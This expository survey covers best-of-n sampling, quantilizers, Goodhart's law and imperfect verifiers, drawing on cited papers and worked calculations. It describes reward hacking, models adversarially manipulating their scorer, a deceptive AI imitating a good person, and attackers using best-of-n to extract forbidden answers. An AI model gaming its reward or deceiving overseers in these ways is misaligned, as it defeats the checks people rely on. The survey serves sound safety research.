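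Best-of-n has nearly the right form. Its factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), so when there are no ties it solves the problem exactly for a different score, the logarithm of an answer's rank u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* makes this connection and calls the resulting trade-off between win rate and KL divergence the best possible. Strictly, best-of-n falls slightly short of the optimum. At 0.636 nats, the KL divergence for n = 4, the highest achievable win rate is 0.804 and best-of-4 reaches 0.800. At n = 64 the two win rates agree to four decimal places.

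The case for best-of-n is weaker for the average score than for the win rate. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n and the ideal solution become equivalent in the limit of very long answers, for a simplified model in which every token is independent of the others. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided the score is a sum of local contributions.

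Both results let n grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 candidates, and a 200-token answer needs nearly 500 million. The newer theorem also shows only that the difference per token vanishes, so the difference over a whole answer could remain large. Neither result establishes much about n = 64. Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that, for a single-token output, the two methods coincide if and only if the scores follow one particular exponential curve, which no finite vocabulary can match perfectly.

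The KL divergence from the base model also limits how much any method can raise the average score. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence if extreme scores are rare enough under the base model (if the scores have sub-Gaussian tails). When scores follow a bell curve, the limit is √(2·KL) standard deviations. For best-of-64, where the KL divergence is 3.17 nats, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations and the average gain is about 2.3.

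These results concern the score used for selection, which is only a proxy. If a developer replaced the reward model with a table that assigns every possible answer a random number, best-of-64 would still beat a single sample 98.5% of the time by that score, with the same near-optimal trade-off, but the answers would be no better on average. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the method's effectiveness depends critically on the quality of the proxy. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the true win rate if the proxy rarely puts two typical answers in the wrong order, though too large an n can still make the answers worse.

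### A limit on harm that holds for any scorer

Whatever scorer is used, best-of-n can make any class of answers at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. For example, if the base model gives dangerous advice on a particular prompt with probability ε, best-of-n does so with probability at most n·ε.

Best-of-n always returns one of its n draws, so it can return a harmful answer only if at least one draw is harmful. Each draw is harmful with probability ε. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that best-of-n returns a harmful answer is at most n·ε.

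The argument applies to any rule that returns one of n candidates, including weighted sums, majority votes and filters that sometimes abstain, even if an adversary designed the scorer. When the draws are independent, the maximum probability of returning a harmful answer is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a scorer that ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one reaches it.

If the base model answers harmfully once in a million samples and n is 64, then even with the worst possible scorer the returned answer is harmful at most 64 times in a million, or about once in 15,600 prompts. That is reassuring for many uses, but whether it is good enough depends on the number of prompts and the kind of harm. Over 100 million prompts, it allows up to 6,400 harmful answers on average, compared with 100 from single samples.

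At a harm rate of 1% and n = 100, however, the bound n·ε is 100%, which is no limit. The exact maximum, 63%, is little better. The scorer determines the actual rate, which could be anywhere from practically zero, if it always puts harmful answers last, to 63%, if it always puts them first.

A developer has to know ε to use the bound. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful answers, and the result applies only to the mix of prompts sampled, while an attacker picks prompts for which ε is high. Beirami and colleagues point out that an attacker can also get forbidden answers out of a model that rarely gives them by running best-of-n with a score that rewards harm.

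A limit on KL divergence protects much less well against rare harms, because it is an average over all answers. If a distribution has moved by K nats, the largest probability x that it can give to the harmful class satisfies

x·log(x/ε) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) = K.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one in a million answers. Best-of-64 sampling can raise that rate to at most 0.0064%, while staying within a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the original model. A model fine-tuned to the same divergence could show the behaviour in up to about 27% of answers, so a limit on KL divergence alone does not give fine-tuning a comparable guarantee.

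Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, and this limit applies to good outputs as well as harmful ones. If the base model produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return one at most 64 times in a million, even with a perfect proof checker.

### Quantilizers

In best-of-n, drawing more candidates always means selecting harder. A quantilizer separates the strength of selection from the number of candidates. It ranks the possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of some trusted base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Taylor was concerned with AI systems that maximize an incomplete goal, such as a system told to make money on the stock market that disregards whether it causes a crash.

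A program could draw 100 answers from a language model and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random, so that q = 0.1. On average, the 100 draws contain 100·ε harmful answers. Even if all of these reach the top ten, each has a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the returned answer is harmful with probability at most 10·ε. A harm rate of 1% can therefore rise to at most 10%, compared with 63% for best-of-100. The returned answer also tends to score lower, beating a single sample 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. Drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random from the top 100 would give the same bound of 10·ε.

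Another way to build a quantilizer is to set a threshold that a fraction q of the base model's answers reach, and return the first sampled answer that reaches it. This takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues calculate that this rule has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the base model and a win rate of 1 − q/2 against it. With q = 1/4, the win rate is 0.875, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4, and both rules can make an answer at most four times as common. The quantilizer's KL divergence is also higher, at 1.39 nats compared with 0.64. Best-of-n is close to ideal for limiting KL divergence, while the quantilizer is ideal for limiting the factor by which any answer can become more common.

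Taylor's argument for quantilizers runs as follows:

1. The score leaves out some harms, and nobody knows which high-scoring answers cause them.
2. Answers from the base distribution cause little harm on average, counting harm as a cost that is never negative.
3. Picking at random from the top fraction q makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as before.
4. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution: ten times for q = 0.1, and a hundred times for q = 0.01.
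5. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

Steps 3 to 5 are mathematics. Step 5 holds because, if no answer can become more than 1/q times as likely, we get the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring answers by 1/q, starting from the top, until they add up to 1.

The claim that the base distribution is safe is the doubtful step in the argument. MIRI's summary suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay that applies the idea to language models, suggests prompting a model to write as a good and capable person would. It then objects that the model might write as someone who merely believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a good person. In the discussion below the essay, one reader calls an unsafe base distribution a more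 important weakness than the loss of safety from selection. If the base model's answers are harmful 1% of the time, every answer from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be harmful.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose one answer in a million does ten million units of damage and the rest do none. The average damage is then ten units per answer, but a developer who tested 10,000 answers would most likely have seen no damage. Another reader points out that the guarantee disappears if there is no limit to how bad an answer can be.

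The essay also gives reasons to doubt that quantilizers are worth using. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 needs about a thousand samples per answer, and the more it improves on the base model, the weaker its guarantee becomes. One reply in the discussion is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than a system that maximizes the score without restraint, not safer than the base model. That seems right, but it makes the method useful only where a modest improvement on ordinary answers is enough. MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the permitted increase in harm can compound across decisions.

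How close a quantilizer comes to its worst-case harm depends on where the harmful answers rank by score. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's answers are harmful. If they are spread evenly over all scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the base model. If they all lie in the top 1% of scores, the rate is 10%, a hundredfold increase and the most that q = 0.01 allows. If they are the highest-scoring answers, lowering q to 0.001 makes every returned answer harmful. Taylor's stock-market example is of this kind, since a strategy that crashes the market may also be among the most profitable.

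## Why the highest-scoring answer is overrated

A candidate's score reflects both its quality and the scorer's error, so the highest-scoring candidate tends to be good but also overrated. Similarly, when several bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n.

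*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for anyone who chooses between options by their estimated value. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their earlier figures, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options differ more in true value.

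### Overrated but still better

Suppose the true quality of a base model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's error follows the same curve, independently of quality, and the score is the sum of the two. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of a high score on average. The true quality of the top-scoring answer therefore averages 1.25.

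| n | Average top score | True quality of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is error at every n. With 16 draws, a perfect scorer would have reached 1.77 instead of 1.25. In this example, a larger pool still improves the answer, even though the score overstates its quality by more.

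Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, and shrinking noisier estimates more. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which answer ranks first. Shrinking affects the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If one answer scores 3 with error variance 3 and another scores 2 with error variance 1, the scores shrink to 0.75 and 1, so the second answer is chosen.

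The correction matters when an answer must meet a minimum quality, even if it doesn't change which answer ranks first. A developer who needs a quality of at least 2 might accept an answer with a top score of 2.5, but its expected quality is only 1.25.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

This kind of overrating is the mildest case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in a 2018 piece for MIRI, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them in more detail.

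- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so part of a high score is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The winner's curse belongs here.
- Extremal: the relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values of the proxy. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well and the strangest ones badly.
- Causal: the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selection then finds answers that are longer but no better.
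- Adversarial: the model that writes the answers actively manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak for this, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional effect as the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects it. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger. As n grows, best-of-n selects answers with more extreme scores, so whether more draws help depends on how good those answers are.

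### When another draw makes the answer worse

Let an answer's rank u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower, as in the calculation of KL divergence. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. If the scorer is at all accurate, Q rises over most of the range of u.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the expected true quality of best-of-n, V(n), from this one curve. Best-of-n multiplies the frequency of answers at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so V(n) is the average of Q with those weights:

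V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The formula fits the earlier multiplication example, in which a faulty scorer put the wrong answer 418 above the correct 408. The answer 398 occupies the ranks from 0 to 0.3, 408 those from 0.3 to 0.8, and 418 the rest. Q is 0, 1 and 0 over these three ranges, so V(n) = 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. The success rate is highest at n = 2, where it is 55%, and every further draw lowers it.

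The formula depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. For large n, nearly all the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ lies close to u = 1. With 64 draws, the selected answer comes from the top 1/64 of the base model's answers by score 63% of the time and from the top 5% about 96% of the time, so how well the scorer ranks the other 95% hardly matters.

The effect of one more draw has a similar formula. A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the quality of the result then changes by the difference in Q between their ranks. The chance that the current best lies below rank u and the new candidate above it is uⁿ(1 − u), so

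V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at rank u. The weights are never negative. If Q never falls, another draw can never hurt on average, and if another draw does hurt, Q must fall somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so a fall in Q at the 99th percentile has the most effect when n is about 99.

Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) has at most as many turning points as Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, true quality does the same as n grows, and a developer can find the best n by increasing it until another draw no longer helps. Khalaf and colleagues, who used the same formula earlier, state a theorem that true quality can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality. The theorem holds only if Q turns at most once. For example, suppose a scorer ranks wrong answers in the bottom half and between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles,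 and correct answers everywhere else. Best-of-n is then right 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with ten, 10% with a thousand and almost always with a hundred thousand.

### What the largest errors look like

The very highest-scoring answers can be worse than those with merely high scores. Whether they are depends on the distribution of the scorer's errors, especially how quickly large errors become rare.

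Suppose half of the answers are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is the quality plus an error that doesn't depend on it. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the answer is correct and 10 if it is wrong. The odds that the answer is correct are the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10. This ratio behaves differently for three common types of error:

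| Error distribution | Correct at score 3 | Correct at score 10 | Correct at score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (standard deviation 1) | 92% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

If errors in the score follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), each additional unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of a correct answer. Under a Laplace distribution, each additional unit cuts the probability by the same factor, so a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so very large errors are far more common than under the other two. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99, so a score that high is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

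Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any quality that has a best and a worst possible value, provided the errors are independent of it. As n grows:

- With Gaussian errors, true quality rises towards the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors, it rises to a plateau between the average answer and the best possible one.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that of an average answer, so if selection helps at all, some finite n is best.

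Even with Gaussian scoring errors, quality improves slowly as n grows. If quality is spread evenly over its range, halving the remaining distance to the best value eventually requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 draws to 100 million. With heavy-tailed errors, the best n can be small. For answers that are correct half of the time, the best n is 5 when the errors follow a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values and mainly reduces the maximum gain from selection.

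The conclusion about Gaussian errors depends on their being equally large for good and bad answers. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of the error, σ(r), varies with the quality r. The probability density of a score s is then roughly

exp(−(s − r)² / 2σ(r)²).

When s is very large, the s² term dominates the exponent, and its coefficient depends only on σ(r). The highest scores therefore come from whichever quality level has the noisiest scores. If that is the worst level, best-of-n ends up returning the worst answers, which are worse than a random draw on average, even though every error is Gaussian with mean zero.

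Gui and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated data, with n up to 512 and 20,000 candidate pools in each test. In the main set, quality was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and its correlation with the score ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. With Gaussian errors, the true quality of the highest-scoring answer was still rising at n = 512 in every test. With Laplace errors, it showed no reliable fall in any test. With Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it fell in all 24 tests.

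A higher correlation between score and true quality delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.5, true quality peaked at n = 12 and had dropped by 0.50 at n = 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and dropped by 0.30. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom caused no fall within 512 draws, though in theory quality must eventually fall.

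The simulations also included Gaussian errors that were larger on bad answers. True quality fell in four of these six tests. In the worst, it fell by 1.94, which made best-of-512 worse than picking at random, since no answer can exceed 1.73 and a random answer averages 0. When the errors were larger on good answers, quality rose throughout.

This agreement is unsurprising, since most of the simulated data met the theorems' assumptions. The simulations are more informative about how many draws it takes for heavy tails to matter. Heavy tails can do damage within a few dozen draws, while slightly heavy ones may make no visible difference at any n a developer would pay for.

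### Quality without an upper limit

The results above assume that quality has a best possible value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead lets quality be arbitrarily high and examines how the average true quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If scoring errors are independent of quality and their tail is thinner than any exponential, the average grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to that of the base model.

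In the heavy-tailed case, an answer that scores 1,000 is most likely an ordinary answer with an error of about 1,000. An answer of quality 3 would need an error of 997, which is barely more likely, so selecting for a high score does almost nothing to favour better answers. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected answers are no worse on average than unselected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes the useless from the harmful: optimising the proxy further is useless under its weak form of the law and harmful under its strong form.

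The main theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns training with a KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A trained model could raise the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which adds at least 10 to its average score with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. It could instead raise the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000, which also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily small while the score rises and true quality stays the same.

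Best-of-n cannot make such a change, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. The first step alone would take ten million draws. Best-of-n is still subject to the weaker effect, in which more draws stop improving the answer.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. If so, heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the falls in quality that other researchers had observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the errors depend on quality.

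### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how little a scorer's errors need to depend on quality before raising the score threshold stops improving the answers. Quality follows a standard bell curve. The scorer is exactly right about every answer with a quality above 1 or below −1, and makes Gaussian errors with variance 4 on the ordinary answers in between. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, an answer with a true quality of 6 is far rarer than an ordinary answer scored 5 too high, so as the threshold rises, nearly all the answers above it are ordinary and their average quality approaches 1. If the errors were independent of quality, the average would rise without limit.

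Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two further cases. In one, quality and error together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, the average quality is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the one-half from the example at the start. The fraction does not depend on m, so quality keeps rising if a + c is positive and falls from the start if a + c is negative. Dependence between quality and error is therefore not enough on its own to make quality rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that quality rises.

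In the other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and large errors are more likely on bad answers. Quality is at least 0 and averages 1. For one choice of error distribution, answers that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. If the heavy-tailed errors were independent of quality, that average would stay near 1, the same as without selection. Here selection drives quality towards its worst possible value, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that within this family, a lighter error tail makes quality fall faster, so the usual rule that lighter tails are safer fails when errors and quality are linked.

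### Correct and incorrect answers compete

For problems with a right answer, best-of-n can be analysed without separating the score into quality and error. It succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study how this comparison changes as n grows in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

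Whether sampling a second answer helps depends on a, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds when both candidates are correct, or when only one is correct and it scores higher. If the base model is right with probability p, the success rate is p² + 2p(1 − p)a, which is greater than p exactly when a is greater than one half.

With many draws, the upper tails of the two score distributions decide the outcome. If both are Gaussian, the highest score among the correct candidates is roughly μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n), where μ_c is their mean score and σ_c their standard deviation. The highest score among the wrong ones is roughly μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n). The means matter most at first, but they stay fixed while the other term grows, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins. Combining the beginning with the end gives four phases:

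| Going from one draw to two | With very many draws | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| success rate rises | almost always right | steady improvement |
| success rate falls | almost always right | worse at first, then better |
| success rate rises | almost always wrong | better at first, then worse |
| success rate falls | almost always wrong | steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues had listed the same four courses. In the third, which is inference-time reward hacking, correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate the n at which the wrong answers catch up by setting the two maxima equal:

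n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is nearly 3,000. This modest change in spread turns a problem that appears in ordinary use into one that few developers would ever encounter. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out how many of the candidates are correct. In simulations with Gaussian scores and success rates per draw between 5% and 50%, all four courses appeared where the theory predicts them, and n* was close to the best n.

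The two theories agree where they overlap. If quality is simply right or wrong, Q(u) is the share of correct answers at rank u, and it falls when wrong answers become more common relative to correct ones as scores rise. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy-tailed score distribution does not by itself indicate a problem. If the correct answers' scores have the heavy tail, more draws keep helping. A developer therefore can't diagnose the problem from a plot of the scores without knowing which answers are right.

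Even when correct answers tend to score highest as n grows, the failure rate falls slowly if scores are Gaussian. It falls roughly as a power of n, so each doubling of n divides it by only about the same factor. With a perfect checker and a 10% success rate per draw, by contrast, the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000 with 100 draws and less than 1 in a billion with 200.

The theory treats one prompt at a time. The best n can be small for some prompts and large for others, so average performance across prompts may peak at more than one value of n.

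### Is an accurate reward model enough?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. But even a highly accurate model can be unsafe to select with. Two invented reward models illustrate this, both scoring answers from a base model that answers correctly half the time.

Model A scores every correct answer above every wrong one, except for a small group of wrong answers that get the highest scores of all. This group makes up 1% of the base model's answers. Model A ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 98% of the time. Model B is much noisier: in any pool, each correct answer is three times as likely as each wrong one to get the top score, so it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one only 75% of the time.

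| n | Correct with model A (98% accurate) | Correct with model B (75% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% |
| 64 | 53% | 75% |
| 256 | 8% | 75% |

Model A is much better for small pools but fails badly for large ones, because a pool of 256 draws almost certainly contains an answer that it overrates, and that answer is selected. This flaw barely affects Model A's accuracy, which is averaged over all pairs of answers, because it shows up in only 2% of them.

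Gui and colleagues also simulated a less contrived case, with Gaussian errors that were larger on bad answers. The scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but answers still got worse beyond n = 32. Accuracy was still useful on the real reward models they tested, where it predicted where a limit on n would help about as well as their own measure of quality among the top-scoring answers. Models with low accuracy often had a bad upper tail too, though this isn't mathematically necessary.

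Plotting true quality against n is a more direct test, but it covers only the values of n the developer has tried. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their results with n draws differ by at most nδ times the range of possible quality. If model A's flaw affected only the top 0.01% of answers, it would lower the success rate of best-of-64 by at most 0.64 percentage points, too little to notice in most tests. With 100,000 draws, model A would almost always return a wrong answer.

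## What happens when a pass/fail check accepts wrong answers

Unit tests either pass or fail a program, and a judge model can likewise be limited to marking an answer correct or incorrect. Neither check gives a score that selection could push to an extreme. The simplest way to use such a check is to draw answers until one passes. On a single task, allowing more draws never lowers the success rate, though it can when answers are selected by a faulty score. But the success rate stops rising, often well short of 100%, because the check also accepts some wrong answers.

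### The precision ceiling

A check's true acceptance rate, τ, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the base model is right with probability p, one draw gives an accepted correct answer with probability τp and an accepted wrong answer with probability f(1 − p). The check therefore accepts a draw with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

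The program returns an answer unless all n draws fail, so it returns one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Whichever draw passes first, it is correct with probability τp/s, because the draws are independent and earlier rejections don't change the odds. Multiplying the two gives

P(the program returns a correct answer) = [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] · τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The first factor approaches 1 as n grows. The second factor, the check's precision on this task, doesn't depend on n, so the success rate can't exceed it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds when the program draws all n candidates and picks one at random from those that pass.

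The table shows results for a check that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, on a task that the base model gets right 20% of the time and on a harder one that it gets right 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, the program returns nothing.

| Draws | Correct (model right 20%) | Wrong (model right 20%) | Correct (model right 2%) | Wrong (model right 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
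| 4 | 50% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| 16 | 70% | 29% | 14% | 72% |
| 64 | 70% | 30% | 16% | 84% |

The ceilings are 70% and 16%. On the harder task, going from 4 draws to 64 adds about 10 percentage points of correct answers and 51 points of wrong ones.

Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p. A pass multiplies those odds by τ/f, the rate at which correct answers pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. That ratio is 9.5 here, so odds of 1 to 49 become 9.5 to 49, a probability of about 16%. Drawing more answers doesn't raise this probability, because each answer that passes has the same odds of being correct.

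The ceiling hardly matters with a good check and few draws. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n·f, compared with a check that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong answer. For f = 0.1% and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) were the first to state the problem clearly, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, each with a few unit tests, along with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions that other researchers had already extended with many more tests. They used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the measure of true quality. They evaluated at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

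One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned each number into an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the function passed.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, precision (the share of passing programs that were correct) was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of draws would have let them match it. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect, but such tasks were common. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

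A wrong answer that passes can be worse than no answer, for instance when the bug is a security hole. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty C for each wrong one that passed, and gave an abstention 0. Returning an accepted answer is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds C/(1 + C). At C = 4 that threshold is 80%, which accepted answers miss even on the easier task in the table. In their experiments at C = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, with no penalty for computation. Across their settings the best limit was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty for errors was high enough. For some model families, including Code Llama, it was much higher at low penalties, and they could not explain the difference.

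Even though attempts are independent, a program accepted on the fifth attempt can be less likely to be correct than one accepted on the first, because tasks differ in difficulty and the tests reject more programs on hard tasks. In a simplified model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them has an 87% chance of being correct. The rest are hard, and the chance is 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. If the tests reject the first two attempts, the probability that the task is hard is 97%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the developer does best to stop after those two attempts.

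The same reasoning lets a developer estimate the damage from the pass rate alone. Suppose a check never rejects a correct answer, and one answer in m passes. Rearranging a formula from *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing answers that are wrong:

f(m − 1)/(1 − f).

If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 1% when half of all answers pass and about 50% when one in fifty passes. In the paper's test on mathematical problems, human experts re-examined accepted answers. The share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to get a pass, and judge models underestimated that share. Developers who collect training data this way therefore get their least reliable examples on the problems that are hardest for their model.

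Better base models raise the ceiling, but they also raise f. Working largely from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar computed how often the original HumanEval tests accept a wrong program. The rate was 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it rose almost in step with ability. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which rises, presumably because strong models make subtler mistakes. Both trends can hold at once because precision also depends on how often the model is right. With τ = 1, a model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 1.5% reaches a precision of 88%, while one that is right 85% of the time with an f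 of 31% reaches 95%.

A developer who upgrades the base model can't assume that the old false acceptance rate still applies. If the check is a reward model with a threshold, retuning the threshold may be enough to correct for the change. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers more often from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset each threshold to accept 90% of correct answers from either model, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often.

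### How strict the check should be

A higher threshold usually lowers both f and τ. The two rates affect the ceiling only through their ratio, f/τ, but a check that rejects many correct answers needs more draws to get near it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage and the full trade-off between the two rates (the ROC curve) determine how far selection falls short of the best possible result.

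Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. An open model with 32 billion parameters wrote the patches, and a judge model estimated the probability that each was correct. When there was only one patch per issue, returning it only if the estimate reached 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the program discarded correct patches and had no others to return. A lenient threshold worked best with two patches per issue, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

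Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates and the difficulty of the tasks from a small labelled sample, then picks the number of draws, the mix of base models, and the number of judge calls or the threshold. On tasks outside the sample, some version of SPLIT always came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as "always use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The data came from public releases covering 26 models and 175 software agents. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates may not carry over to current models, although the formula does.

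### Asking more judges

If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, passing both would multiply an answer's odds of being correct by 9.5 twice. Precision on the 2% task would rise from 16% to 65%. Asking several judge models would probably help less, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, each assessed by eight judge models. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. A majority vote among the judges makes acceptance of such an answer more certain.

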